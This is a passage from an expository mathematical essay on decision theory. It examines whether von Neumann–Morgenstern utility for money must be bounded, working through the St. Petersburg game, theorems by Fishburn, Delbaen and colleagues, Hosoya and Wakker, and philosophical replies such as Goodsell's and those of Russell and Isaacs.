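which tends to 85 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. We get the same upper limit as if a sure amount with a utility of 85 existed.

Spinu and Wakker use a similar cut to show that monotonicity implies this weaker version of dominance when lotteries are countably additive. This needs an argument when the utility curve is flat up to a jump. Suppose utility is 1 from 80 up and 0 below, and take a lottery spread evenly between 0 and 80. With probability 1 it pays an amount as good as 70, so dominance implies that the lottery is no better than a sure 70. Monotonicity alone implies only that it is no better than a sure 80. Spinu and Wakker say that an earlier version of their paper missed this, and they thank Samuel Drapeau, a coauthor of the 2011 theorem, for pointing it out. Their result means that the theorem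 of Delbaen and colleagues follows from a more general one that Fishburn proved in *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975). They still find the 2011 theorem especially appealing because it uses no advanced concepts.

### What the bound on money does

If $u$ is nondecreasing on the closed interval from 0 to 100, its values lie between $u(0)$ and $u(100)$, so every lottery's expected utility does too and is therefore finite. The bound on money serves only this purpose and doesn't restrict the shape of the curve. For example, $1 - \sqrt{1 - x/100}$ is convex and its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 100, but its values stay between 0 and 1, and the uniform lottery has an expected utility of 1/3.

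Monotonicity and the closed interval both matter here. Someone who prefers smaller positive amounts to larger ones could have $u(0) = 0$ and $u(x) = 1/x$ for every other amount. This $u$ has no upper bound even though the range of money does, and the uniform lottery has infinite expected utility.

The interval also has to include its largest amount. Suppose money is measured in thousands of dollars, lotteries can pay any amount from 0 up to but not including 100, and $u(x) = x/(100 - x)$, which increases everywhere. The uniform lottery pays between 50 and 75 with probability 1/4, between 75 and 87.5 with probability 1/8, and so on, halving the probability each time. Utility at the bottom of these ranges is 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so each range adds at least 1/4 to expected utility. Since there are infinitely many ranges, expected utility is infinite, as it can be when gains are unlimited.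 This can happen even though every prize is below 100,000 dollars, because without a largest amount, an increasing utility function can be unbounded.

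## Why do unlimited gains force utility to be bounded?

Suppose the running example has no ceiling on gains and the last stretch of the curve continues forever, so that $u(x) = 25 + 0.75x$ for all $x \ge 60$. A casino offers a game in which it tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, which has probability $1/2^n$, the game pays $2^n$ thousand dollars.

Each prize up to 32 adds 1.5 to expected utility, and each larger prize adds slightly more than 0.75. Since there are infinitely many prizes, the expected utility is infinite.

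The game's expected utility is finite if gains have a ceiling and the game pays the ceiling whenever the prize would exceed it. Raising the ceiling from $2^N$ to $2^{N+1}$ raises the payout by $2^N$ with probability $1/2^N$, which adds exactly 0.75 to expected utility once the ceiling is above 60.

| Ceiling (dollars) | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64,000 | 9.8 | 6,500 |
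| about 1 million | 12.8 | 8,500 |
| about 1 billion | 20.3 | 13,500 |
| about 550 trillion | 34.5 | 23,000 |

This is the St. Petersburg game, which Fishburn traces to Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicholas in 1713. Nicholas asked why people would sell a ticket for a small sum when its average payout is infinite. Daniel answered with logarithmic utility. In 1728, Gabriel Cramer had already proposed using the square root of the payout as its utility, which makes the game worth a little under 6 dollars if the prizes are in dollars.

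Both answers work only for these prizes. If the $n$th prize is $4^n$, its square root is $2^n$, so every prize adds 1 to Cramer's sum. Prizes of $e^{2^n}$ have the same effect for the logarithm. If $u$ has no upper bound, then for every $n$ some amount has a utility of at least $2^n$, and someone can offer it with probability $1/2^n$. Wakker credits Karl Menger with seeing this problem in 1934.

### The proof from countable mixtures

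A person who prefers a game with infinite expected utility to every sure amount violates the Archimedean axiom. Suppose that amounts of money start at 0 and have no upper limit, and that the person ranks every lottery, including every *countable mixture*, which combines infinitely many lotteries with probabilities that add up to 1. If the three axioms and monotonicity hold, $u$ must be bounded.

1. The three axioms supply an affine $U$ that gives every lottery a real number. Set $u(0) = 0$.
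2. Suppose $u$ has no upper bound. Choose amounts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with $u(x_n) \ge 2^n$, and let $p$ pay $x_n$ with probability $1/2^n$.
3. Let $p_N$ pay the same as $p$ for the first $N$ prizes and 0 otherwise. This is a simple lottery, so $U(p_N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} 2^{-n}u(x_n) \ge N$.
4. Since $p$ first-order dominates $p_N$, monotonicity gives $U(p) \ge N$. This is true for every $N$, and no real number is that large.

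In the running example, the person prefers the game to a sure 1,000 dollars, and the 1,000 dollars to nothing. The Archimedean axiom then requires that some small enough chance of playing the game, with nothing otherwise, is worse than the 1,000 dollars. But even a one-in-a-million chance of playing is better than the 1,000 dollars. Showing this with a version of the game that has a ceiling would take about two million doublings, and the ceiling would have about 600,000 digits.

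Fishburn proves a similar theorem for prizes of any kind, using dominance instead of monotonicity. We can arrange the prizes in the proof so that each is better than the one before. If the first $N$ prizes don't come up, every remaining prize is at least as good as $x_{N+1}$, so by dominance the rest of the lottery is too. The rest of the lottery therefore has utility at least $2^{N+1}$, and it has probability $1/2^N$, so again $U(p)$ exceeds every number. The same argument with very bad prizes shows that $u$ has a lower bound.

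Delbaen and colleagues reach boundedness by proving a kind of continuity. They measure the distance between two lotteries by adding up the differences in their probabilities, which gives at most 2. If the three axioms and monotonicity hold for all lotteries over an interval of money, limited or not, there is a number $M$ such that

$$|U(p) - U(q)| \le M \times \text{distance}(p, q).$$

No two lotteries can therefore differ in utility by more than $2M$, so $u$ is bounded. The proof that such an $M$ exists also uses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Without such an $M$, some shifts of probability, all of the same size, would raise $U$ by more than 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each shift splits into an improvement and a worsening, neither larger than the original shift. Adding the improvements with these weights would give a single shift of finite size that raises $U$ by more than any number, which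 is impossible.

Someone with a debt due at every multiple of 100 can still have a bounded $u$. For example, the jumps in $u$ could be 20, 10, 5 and so on, which add up to 40.

### What happens without monotonicity

Fishburn notes that without monotonicity or dominance, the three axioms allow $u$ to be unbounded even when they apply to all lotteries. Under the axioms, $U$ is still finite for the St. Petersburg game, but the integral of $u$ is infinite, so expected utility no longer represents the preferences.

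As with the uniform lottery, the utilities of sure amounts don't determine the game's utility. We could set it to 1, for example, and then assign values to all the other lotteries so that $U$ stays affine. This last step uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees such an assignment exists without giving a formula for it.

The resulting preferences are absurd. The person prefers a sure 1,000 dollars, which has a utility of 1.5, to a game that never pays less than 2,000. Giving the game a higher value still produces an absurd preference. If the value is 1,000, the person prefers some version of the game with a ceiling on its payoffs to the game without one.

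### Weak continuity bounds utility even for simple lotteries

The proof above needs a lottery with infinitely many prizes. If we allow only simple lotteries, the three axioms and monotonicity are compatible with an unbounded $u$, but weak continuity is not. Hosoya proves this incompatibility using lotteries with only two prizes.

In the running example, let $P_n$ pay $2^{n+1}$ thousand dollars with probability $1/2^n$ and nothing otherwise. For $n = 20$, this is roughly a one-in-a-million chance of 2.1 billion dollars. Every $P_n$ has an expected utility above 1.5, so the person prefers it to a sure 1,000 dollars. But as $n$ grows, $P_n$ converges weakly to a sure 0, because the probability of a nonzero payoff shrinks to 0 and a bounded continuous function $f$ differs from $f(0)$ by at most a fixed amount. Weak continuity then implies that a sure 0 is at least as good as a sure 1,000 dollars,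 which is false.

This argument works for any $u$ without an upper bound, if we choose prizes that grow fast enough. Hosoya regards this as a serious problem because it rules out $\sqrt{x}$ and $\log x$, which economists use routinely. The argument is also a reason to doubt weak continuity. From each $P_n$ to the next, the prize doubles and its probability halves, and it isn't obvious that a reasonable person must stop caring about such a lottery as $n$ grows.

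### Curvature and bounds

Whether $u$ can be bounded depends on its curvature and on whether gains or losses have a limit. Suppose $u$ is increasing and take two amounts $a < b$. The line through $(a, u(a))$ and $(b, u(b))$ has a positive slope $s$.

Let $s > 0$ be the slope of the line through $(a, u(a))$ and $(b, u(b))$, where $a < b$. If $u$ is convex, the curve lies on or above this line to the right of $b$, so $u(x) \ge u(b) + s(x - b)$. If gains are unlimited, $u$ is therefore unbounded above. If $u$ is concave, the curve lies on or below the line to the left of $a$, so $u(x) \le u(a) - s(a - x)$. If losses are unlimited, $u$ is therefore unbounded below.

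| Range of money | Increasing convex $u$ | Increasing concave $u$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor and ceiling, both included | always bounded | always bounded |
| Floor included, no ceiling | never bounded | can be bounded, e.g. $1 - e^{-x}$ |
| Ceiling included, no floor | can be bounded, e.g. $e^x$ | never bounded |
| No floor and no ceiling | never bounded | never bounded |

The utility function $e^x$ describes someone who likes every fair gamble, even though losses are unlimited. Its slope tends to 0 as losses grow, so extra losses eventually hardly matter. Further losses similarly matter little to a person so far in debt that bankruptcy would cancel them.

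If neither gains nor losses have a limit, a bounded increasing $u$ is neither convex nor concave. *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) points out that this is awkward for economics, where most models assume a concave $u$. The standard theorem with weak continuity makes $u$ bounded, so on the whole line it rules out an increasing concave $u$ and requires a non-concave one, such as Markowitz's or the simpler $x/(1 + |x|)$, which is convex for losses and concave for gains.

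Even if wealth cannot be negative, a common family of concave utility functions is unbounded when wealth can be any positive amount. The family consists of $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ for positive $\gamma$ other than 1, and $\log x$ for $\gamma = 1$. The function has no upper bound if $\gamma \le 1$, and it falls without limit as wealth approaches 0 if $\gamma \ge 1$, so the logarithm is unbounded in both directions.

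The running curve can keep its convex stretch between 40 and 100, but it has to flatten somewhere after that. For example, let

$$u(x) = 150 - 50\,e^{-0.015(x - 100)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 100.$$

This starts with the old slope of 0.75 at 100 and approaches 150. The St. Petersburg game is then worth about 7,100 dollars.

### Savage's axioms

Savage's axioms, which apply to acts without given probabilities, also imply that utility is bounded. Wakker says Savage hadn't foreseen this. Fishburn published the result in 1970, and a footnote in the 1972 edition of Savage's book records it. Kenneth Arrow found the same for similar axioms in 1971.

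The argument uses three of Savage's conditions:

- *Sure-thing principle.* If two acts pay the same as each other in some event, changing what they both pay there doesn't affect which is better.
- *Small events.* If one act is better than another, we can divide the world into finitely many events such that changing either act's payment to a given amount in any one event doesn't reverse the preference.
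- *Dominance within events.* If every amount an act pays in an event is at least as good as a given amount, the act is at least as good as that amount in that event.

Suppose $u$ has no upper bound. Take disjoint events $E_1, E_2, \dots$ with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and let act $f$ pay $x_n$ if $E_n$ occurs, where $u(x_n) \ge 2^n$ and each payment is better than the one before. By dominance, $f$ is better than any act with finitely many possible payments, by the same argument as in Fishburn's theorem.

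Let $g$ be the same as $f$ except that it pays something better than $x_1$ in $E_1$, so $g$ is better than $f$. By the second condition, we can divide the world into finitely many events such that $g$ remains better than $f$ if we change it to pay 0 in any one of them. At least one of these events, $A$, must contribute an infinite amount to $f$'s expected utility, because finitely many finite contributions can't add up to an infinite total. So $g$ is still better than $f$ after we change it to pay 0 in $A$.

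The two acts now differ only in $A$ and $E_1$. By the sure-thing principle, $g$ is still better if we make both acts pay 0 everywhere else. But $g$ then has only two possible payments, while $f$ still has infinite expected utility from $A$ and so must be better. This is a contradiction, so $u$ has an upper bound.

Most writers have attributed this result to the second and third conditions. Wakker instead blames completeness, which in Savage's theory requires the person to compare all acts, including those with infinite expected utility. He knows of no sensible complete ranking of these. His explanation is plausible, since a person who had no preference between $f$ and $g$ would escape the argument. The drawback is that this person would not prefer $g$, even though it never pays less than $f$ and sometimes pays more.

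### Could anyone offer the game?

One response to the St. Petersburg paradox is that the game can't exist because the world's wealth is finite. In 1977 Lloyd Shapley argued that the offer is a kind of con, since no bank could pay the larger prizes. Robert Aumann replied to Shapley, and Paul Samuelson reviewed the history of the paradox in the same year. Richard Jeffrey had already written that anyone offering the game is a liar, because "he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank."

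The table at the start of this section gives some support to this response. Even if prizes are capped at 550 trillion dollars, roughly all the private wealth in the world, the game is worth only about 23,000 dollars to the person. If the prizes are in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, it is worth about 33 dollars.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, replies that expected utility can be infinite even if the prizes aren't guaranteed. Suppose the casino pays the $n$th prize with probability $1/n$ and otherwise pays nothing. That prize adds at least $0.75/n$ to expected utility, and since $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, expected utility is still infinite. If the probability of payment were $1/n^2$, it would be finite. So the probability of payment has to fall fast enough as the prizes grow to keep expected utility finite, and Goodsell objects that Jeffrey gives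 no reason to think that it does.

This reply is weaker when utility depends on money than when it depends on something like the number of happy lives, which has no obvious physical limit. A dollar is a claim on real goods and services, so a prize of $2^{1000}$ dollars would buy no more than everything there is. Someone who is certain that real wealth has some limit can therefore ignore the game.

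According to Goodsell, the philosophers Martin Smith and Frank Hong deny that the coin could land tails 100 times in a row, because they hold that you know it won't and that whatever you know has probability 1. Goodsell replies with the example of a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, it has some chance of hitting each of infinitely many separate regions. A gamble whose utility is 1/p when the dart hits a region with probability p then has infinite expected utility.

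### Accepting a bound

Arrow and Savage accepted that utility is bounded. A bound seems reasonable for money, but it has odd consequences. With the curve that approaches 150, the person never gives up a sure 60,000 dollars (utility 70) for a gamble that has less than a 47% chance of winning and otherwise pays nothing, however large the prize. They also prefer an even chance of 1,000 dollars or 10 million to an even chance of nothing or 1 billion, because the extra 1,000 dollars adds 1.5 units of utility, while going from 10 million to 1 billion adds almost nothing.

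A higher bound makes such choices less extreme. If the curve has the same slope at 100 but approaches a million instead of 150, the person accepts any chance above about 7 in 100,000 when the prize is large enough. The St. Petersburg game is still worth only about 13,000 dollars, because its value grows with the number of doublings below the bound. A commenter on the online post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* says that with large but bounded utilities everything "adds up to normality".

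The strongest objections to a bound involve goods other than money. Russell and Isaacs's *Infinite Prospects* (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Vann McGee. If utility is bounded, some date is so distant that you should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. In another example, a man named Methuselah prefers any chance of extra years of life, however small, to a sure dollar, as long as the number of years is large enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require an unbounded utility. Goodsell makes a similar point about saving lives. If enough people are already safe, a bounded utility makes saving 99 times as many more people worth less than a chocolate bar.

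Russell and Isaacs also find most of the arguments for a bound unconvincing. Intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, including any sense that it is wrong to pay a lot for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds were willing to pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000.

### Keeping utility unbounded

If $u$ is unbounded, a person who ranks all lotteries and satisfies monotonicity must violate either independence or the Archimedean axiom. Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) keeps independence. In his theory, people can compare any two prospects, never prefer a stochastically dominated one, and rank simple lotteries by expected utility. He proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. The St. Petersburg game is then better than any sure amount it could pay. The theory doesn't imply the expected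 utility formula for every lottery with infinitely many prizes, even among those with finite expected utility.

This leads to strange choices. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, whose utility is linear in money and who owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. A stranger in another town offers her a ticket for a separate game, plus 100 dollars, in exchange for hers. Lin pays 50 dollars for the return trip. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have refused the trade whatever the other ticket had won, so she could have known in advance that the trip would be a waste.

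Lin violates *countable independence*. This condition requires that if each lottery in an infinite list is at least as good as the matching lottery in another list, then mixing each list with the same probabilities preserves the ranking. If at least one lottery with positive probability is strictly better than its match, the first mixture must be strictly better than the second. The St. Petersburg game is enough to show the violation. The game is a mixture of its prizes, and also a mixture, with the same probabilities, of infinitely many copies of itself. If the game is better than each of its prizes, countable independence implies that it is better than itself.

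Russell and Isaacs argue that the reasons for ordinary independence also support countable independence. A person who violates either axiom may choose a plan that is sure to turn out worse than another, or pay to avoid information. They therefore keep countable independence and drop the Archimedean axiom. This still doesn't allow Lin's preferences, because countable independence rules out any infinite sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline.

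Countable independence does allow some lexicographic preferences, in which one prize is infinitely better than another. Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) proves that preferences satisfying countable independence can be represented by a list of bounded utilities, compared in dictionary order. The list may be infinitely long. So giving up the Archimedean axiom replaces one bounded utility with a list of them. Russell and Isaacs say they aren't sure what to think, because Methuselah's preferences still seem reasonable to them.

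Goodsell gives up countable independence instead, because of a version of the two-envelope paradox. Suppose a coin will be tossed many times. One ticket starts counting at the first toss and has a utility of $2^n$ if the first tails comes on its $n$th toss. The other works the same way but starts counting at the second toss. The two tickets have the same probabilities for every prize, so they should be equally good.

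Suppose you learn that, after the first toss, it took $n$ more tosses to get tails. The second ticket then has a utility of $2^n$. The first has a utility of 2 if the first toss was tails and $2^{n+1}$ if it was heads, for an average of $2^n + 1$. So whatever $n$ is, the first ticket is better. Countable independence implies that it was also better before you learned $n$, but this is a contradiction because each utility has the same probability under both tickets. Goodsell concludes that we can't infer which ticket is better from what we would prefer after learning $n$.

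Someone could avoid this contradiction by denying that lotteries with the same probabilities are equally good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, reach this conclusion by extending Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent prices to unbounded gambles. The coin shows why. Let $X$ be the ticket that counts from the first toss, $X'$ the same ticket with heads and tails swapped on the first toss only, and $Z$ the ticket that counts from the second. If it takes $n$ more tosses after the first to get tails, one of $X$ and $X'$ pays 2 and the other pays $2^{n+1}$, while $Z$ pays $2^n$. So in every case

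$$X + X' = 2Z + 2.$$

All three tickets have the same probabilities. If they all had the same value $v$, and the value of a sum were the sum of the values, then $2v$ would equal $2v + 2$, which no finite $v$ satisfies. Someone who keeps the adding rule must therefore value tickets with identical probabilities differently, so their preferences are no longer between lotteries in the sense von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.

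## How can utility stay unbounded without a ceiling on gains?

These proposals all rank every lottery and give up some other principle. We can instead keep the other principles and leave some lotteries unranked. The axioms forced utility to be bounded only because the person had to rank lotteries like the St. Petersburg game. If we remove enough of these lotteries, utility can grow without limit. But we have to choose the remaining set carefully, because on some sets the axioms no longer lead to expected utility.

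### A separate ceiling for each lottery

Suppose every lottery has a largest possible prize, but no single amount limits the prizes of all lotteries. One lottery may pay up to a million dollars and another up to a trillion. A mixture of two such lotteries also has a largest prize, so the axioms still make sense. The St. Petersburg game has no largest prize, so it is excluded.

Delbaen and colleagues prove that the three axioms and monotonicity then give expected utility with a nondecreasing $u$, which may be unbounded. The proof joins the utilities from the closed-interval theorem.

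1. Choose two amounts that the person is not indifferent between, such as 0 and 100. If there are none, a constant $u$ represents the preferences.
2. Choose closed intervals that grow to cover all amounts of money, such as 0 to 1,000, 0 to 10,000 and so on. On each interval, the closed-interval theorem gives a utility function.
3. Rescale each function so that 0 has utility 0 and 100 has utility 100. A function for a larger interval also represents the person's preferences on the smaller one. Since utility is unique once we fix two values, the two functions agree wherever both apply.
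4. Let $u(x)$ be the value on which they agree. Any two lotteries fit inside one of the intervals, so $u$ ranks them correctly.

The two fixed amounts must be the same for every interval. Suppose the curve in the running example continues forever with a slope of 0.75, and we instead set the utility of each interval's largest amount to 1. The utility of 60 would then be 0.09 on the interval up to 1,000 and 0.009 on the interval up to 10,000, so the functions for different intervals would never agree.

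This theorem allows any nondecreasing utility curve. For example, someone with a debt due at every multiple of 100 can now have a utility curve that jumps by 20 at each one. But the theorem doesn't cover normal or exponential distributions, which have no largest prize. Ok and Weaver describe the same gap in a related theorem as a significant shortcoming.

### Continuity without a bound

Many applications also need $u$ to be continuous. Weak continuity would guarantee this, but it would also make $u$ bounded. Hosoya replaces it with *sequential continuity*, which requires a sequence of sets of amounts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ with these properties:

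- Each set is closed and lies in the interior of the next.
- Every amount of money belongs to at least one of the sets.
- Preferences are weakly continuous among lotteries whose prizes all lie in the same $X_n$.

If money runs from 0 upwards, this is the same as requiring weak continuity among lotteries that share a ceiling. The condition therefore doesn't apply to the sequence that earlier ruled out an unbounded $u$, in which the $n$th lottery pays $2^{n+1}$ with probability $1/2^n$, because the prizes eventually exceed any ceiling.

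Hosoya proves that a weak order over simple lotteries has an expected utility representation with a continuous $u$ exactly when it satisfies independence and sequential continuity. If $u$ is continuous, let $X_n$ be the set of amounts with utilities between $-n$ and $n$. Since $u$ is bounded and continuous on $X_n$, preferences are weakly continuous there. For the converse, weak continuity gives a bounded continuous utility on each $X_n$, and fixing the utilities of two amounts makes these functions agree wherever their domains overlap. The result covers unbounded utilities such as $\sqrt{x}$ and $\log x$.

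If each set did not have to lie in the interior of the next, a utility could be continuous on every set and still jump. For example, suppose the debtor's utility jumps at 80, and let $X_n$ contain the amounts from 0 to $80 - 1/n$ and from 80 to $80 + n$. These sets are closed and cover all amounts, and the debtor's utility is continuous on each of them. But each $X_n$ omits the amounts between $80 - 1/n$ and 80, so 80 is not in the interior of any of them.

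### Lotteries with thin enough tails

To include lotteries without a largest prize, we can limit how much probability they give to very large prizes. We choose a continuous function $\psi$ of money, called a growth function, that is never below 1, and rank only the lotteries for which $\psi$ has a finite expected value. With money from 0 upwards, $\psi(x) = 1 + x$ admits the lotteries with a finite average payout, and $\psi(x) = 1 + x^2$ admits those with a finite second moment (the average of the squared prize).

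Delbaen and colleagues prove that if preferences over such a set satisfy the three axioms and monotonicity, expected utility represents them, with a nondecreasing $u$ whose size is at most a constant times $\psi$. A faster-growing $\psi$ therefore allows more utility functions but fewer lotteries:

| Lotteries the person ranks | Nondecreasing utilities allowed |
| --- | --- |
| All lotteries | Bounded ones |
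| Finite average payout | Those that grow no faster than $x$ |
| Finite second moment | Those that grow no faster than $x^2$ |
| Finite expected value of $e^x$ | Those that grow no faster than $e^x$ |
| Bounded range | All |

For the running curve, a finite average payout is enough to keep expected utility finite, because utility is never more than 1.5 times the amount of money. Wakker reports Ryan's 1974 observation that the same is true of every increasing concave curve when money starts at 0, since such a curve stays below some straight line. It is also true of a curve like Friedman and Savage's, which is convex in the middle and concave at the top. A convex stretch therefore doesn't require thinner tails unless it goes on forever.

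Utility $u(x) = x^2$ does require them. Consider a Pareto lottery with exponent 1.5, which pays at least $t$ thousand dollars with probability $t^{-1.5}$ for every $t \ge 1$. Its average payout is 3,000 dollars. If we cap its prizes at $T$, the expected utility is $4\sqrt{T} - 3$, which grows without limit as the cap rises:

| Cap on prizes (dollars) | Average payout (dollars) | Certainty equivalent for $u(x) = x^2$ (dollars) |
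| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2,800 | 6,100 |
| 10 million | 2,980 | 19,900 |
| 1 billion | 2,998 | 63,200 |

As the cap rises, the average payout converges, but the certainty equivalent doesn't. Someone with this utility can't rank the uncapped lottery, though someone with the utility curve from our running example can.

### Two proofs with a growth function

Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied's textbook *Stochastic Finance* contains an older theorem for continuous utilities, which assumes weak order, independence and a modified form of weak continuity. In the modified form, lotteries $p_n$ approach $p$ only if the expected value of $f$ converges for every continuous $f$ that grows no faster than $\psi$, not just for every bounded $f$. A one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize then no longer counts as close to a sure 0. With $\psi(x) = 1 + x$, the lotteries that pay $2^{n+1}$ with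 probability $1/2^n$ and 0 otherwise don't approach a sure 0, because they all have an average payout of 2.

David Dillenberger and R. Vijay Krishna gave a short proof in 2014 that divides $u$ by the growth function. Let $v = u/\psi$, which is bounded. Then

$$\int u\,dp = \int v\,\psi\,dp,$$

so we can replace $u$ with $v$ if we also multiply the probability of each amount by $\psi$ at that amount. The new weights have a finite total because $\psi$ has a finite expected value. For example, let $u(x) = x^2$ and $\psi(x) = 1 + x^2$, and take an even chance of 0 or 3. The weights are $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, and $v$ is 0 at 0 and 0.9 at 3. The weighted sum is 4.5, which is also the expected value of $x^2$.

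Mixing two lotteries averages their weights, and lotteries converge in the modified sense exactly when their weights converge weakly. The theorem for bounded, continuous utilities therefore gives $v$, and multiplying by $\psi$ gives $u$. The weights don't add up to 1, but the functional analysis behind that theorem works for any finite total.

Hosoya finds this approach "a little odd" as a foundation for continuous utility. A suitable $\psi$ exists for any continuous $u$, but it depends on $u$, so the definition of closeness depends on the preferences that are supposed to be continuous.

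Delbaen and colleagues use monotonicity in place of continuity, so $u$ may have jumps. Their proof has three parts.

1. *Limit the growth of $u$.* Set $u(0) = 0$ and suppose $u$ outgrows every multiple of $\psi$. Then there are amounts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with $u(x_n) \ge 2^n\psi(x_n)$. Let a lottery pay $x_n$ with probability $1/(2^n\psi(x_n))$ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $\psi$ is at most $1 + \psi(0)$, so the person has to rank this lottery. But each prize adds at least 1 to expected utility, so by monotonicity the lottery's $U$ exceeds every number, which is impossible. Delbaen and colleagues reach the same limit through their inequality between utility and distance, with the distance now weighted by $\psi$.
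2. *Use the result for bounded ranges.* Every lottery with bounded range belongs to the set, so joining the intervals together gives $U(p) = \int u\,dp$ for these lotteries.
3. *Cut off the tail.* Let $p_n$ be the lottery $p$ conditional on paying at most $n$. As $n$ grows, the tail's contribution to the expected value of $\psi$ tends to 0. By the inequality, $U(p_n)$ tends to $U(p)$. The integral of $u$ under $p_n$ also tends to its value under $p$, because $u$ grows no faster than $\psi$. The two are equal for every $n$, so they are equal in the limit.

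Ok and Weaver obtain a special class of unbounded utilities for lotteries with a finite average payout. Their utilities are *Lipschitz*, which means that the slope between any two points never exceeds some fixed number $L$. The corresponding condition on preferences limits how easily a preference can reverse. Suppose $p \succ q$, and we replace a share $\lambda$ of $p$ with another lottery $p'$ and the same share of $q$ with $q'$. The preference must survive whenever

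$$\lambda < \frac{K}{K + W},$$

where $W$ is the least average distance that prizes have to move to turn $p'$ into $q'$, and $K$ is a positive number that depends only on $p$ and $q$.

A person with a Lipschitz $u$ satisfies this. If $p$ is better than $q$ by $D$ units of utility, the shares that are not replaced still differ by $(1-\lambda)D$, and the replacements can reduce that difference by at most $\lambda LW$. The difference therefore stays positive if $\lambda < K/(K+W)$, where $K = D/L$. The running curve is Lipschitz with $L = 1.5$, even though part of it is convex. The debtor's curve is not Lipschitz, and neither is $x^2$, whose slope grows without bound, or $\sqrt{x}$, whose slope is infinite at 0.

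### A preference that depends only on the tail

The sets so far might suggest that any set of lotteries will do, as long as it leaves out the ones with infinite expected utility. Delbaen and colleagues show otherwise by modifying an example of Föllmer and Schied's. Let all prizes be positive amounts, and let the set contain every lottery for which

$$U(p) = \lim_{t \to \infty} t^2 \times (\text{chance that } p \text{ pays at least } t)$$

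exists and is finite. The person ranks lotteries by this number. For a lottery with a largest prize, the chance is 0 once $t$ passes that prize, so $U$ is 0. For a Pareto lottery with exponent 2, which pays at least $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ when $t \ge 1$, $U$ is 1.

This ranking satisfies the three axioms, because mixing two lotteries averages their chances of paying at least $t$, and so averages the limits. It also satisfies monotonicity, because a dominating lottery has at least as high a chance of paying $t$ or more. But every sure amount has utility 0, so an expected utility formula would give every lottery the value 0, even though the person prefers a 1% chance of playing the Pareto lottery to a sure billion dollars.

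One might object that a person who is indifferent between a dollar and a billion dollars is too strange to matter. But we can add the average payout and rank lotteries by

$$V(p) = (\text{average payout}) + U(p).$$

This is finite for every lottery in the set, and the person now always prefers more money to less. They value each sure amount at face value, but they value the Pareto lottery at 3 although its average payout is 2. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) finds a similar extra term in preferences over acts with unbounded utility, calls it a "bubble", and gives conditions under which it is zero.

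Spinu and Wakker show that the growth-function sets exclude such bubbles because they contain every lottery with a finite expected value of $\psi$. Suppose a bubble exists, so that the tail of some lottery adds at least $\Delta > 0$ to its $U$, however far out the tail begins. Choose a sequence of tails so far out that the $j$th adds at most $1/2^j$ to the expected value of $\psi$, and combine them, each with its own probability, into one new lottery. Its expected value of $\psi$ is finite, so it is in the set. But each tail adds $\Delta$, so its $U$ exceeds every number, which is a contradiction.

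The argument fails for the tail-limit set. Each tail of the Pareto lottery contributes 1 to $U$, so the combined lottery has an infinite limit and is not in the set. The person can keep the bubble because they never have to rank the combined lottery, which would rule it out.

### Conditions on cutting off the tails

A growth function comes from outside the person's preferences. In 1975, Fishburn stated conditions on the preferences themselves that allow unbounded utility. His version for countably additive lotteries uses the weaker form of dominance, which compares lotteries with sure amounts, and a condition on tails. For any lottery $p$ and any simple lottery $q$:

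- If $p \succ q$, then for some amount $x$, the lottery $p$ conditional on paying at most $x$ is at least as good as $q$.
- If $q \succ p$, then for some amount $y$, the lottery $p$ conditional on paying at least $y$ is at most as good as $q$.

So $p$ can't be better than $q$ only because of prizes beyond every limit. The person who ranks lotteries by $V$ violates this condition. They prefer the Pareto lottery, worth 3, to a sure 2.5, but they prefer the sure 2.5 to every version of the lottery with its tail cut off, since those are worth less than 2.

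Suppose the set of lotteries contains all sure amounts, all mixtures of its members and all the conditional lotteries we need, and an affine $U$ represents the preferences. By Fishburn's theorem, $U$ is then a finite expected utility exactly when his two conditions hold. The theorem does not require the utility for money $u$ to be bounded, continuous or concave.

Fishburn removes the prizes above $x$ and spreads their probability proportionally over the remaining prizes. Wakker instead caps the prizes at $x$, which moves all of that probability to $x$. His condition, *truncation-continuity*, requires that if $p \succ q$ for a simple $q$, then some capped version of $p$ is still better than $q$. Similarly, if $q \succ p$, then $q$ must still be better than $p$ after we raise all of $p$'s prizes below some amount $y$ to $y$.

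The difference matters when lotteries are only finitely additive. Suppose money runs from 0 to 1, excluding 0, and $u(x) = x$. A lottery pays 1 with probability one half. Otherwise it pays a positive amount that is, with probability 1, smaller than any given positive number. Its expected utility is 1/2, so it is worse than a sure 3/4. But if we condition on paying at least $y$, only the prize of 1 remains, whatever $y$ is. An expected-utility maximiser therefore violates Fishburn's condition. Under Wakker's condition we instead raise the small prizes to $y$, which gives an expected utility of $1/2 + y/2$, still below 3/4 if $y$ is below 1/2. Fishburn has another condition that works for finitely additive lotteries, but Wakker notes that it is more complicated.

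Wakker also assumes the usual axioms for simple lotteries, his conditional monotonicity, and that each lottery is exactly as good as some simple one. His proof gives each lottery $p$ the value $V(p)$ of an equally good simple lottery, then shows that $V(p)$ is the expected utility $E_u(p)$.

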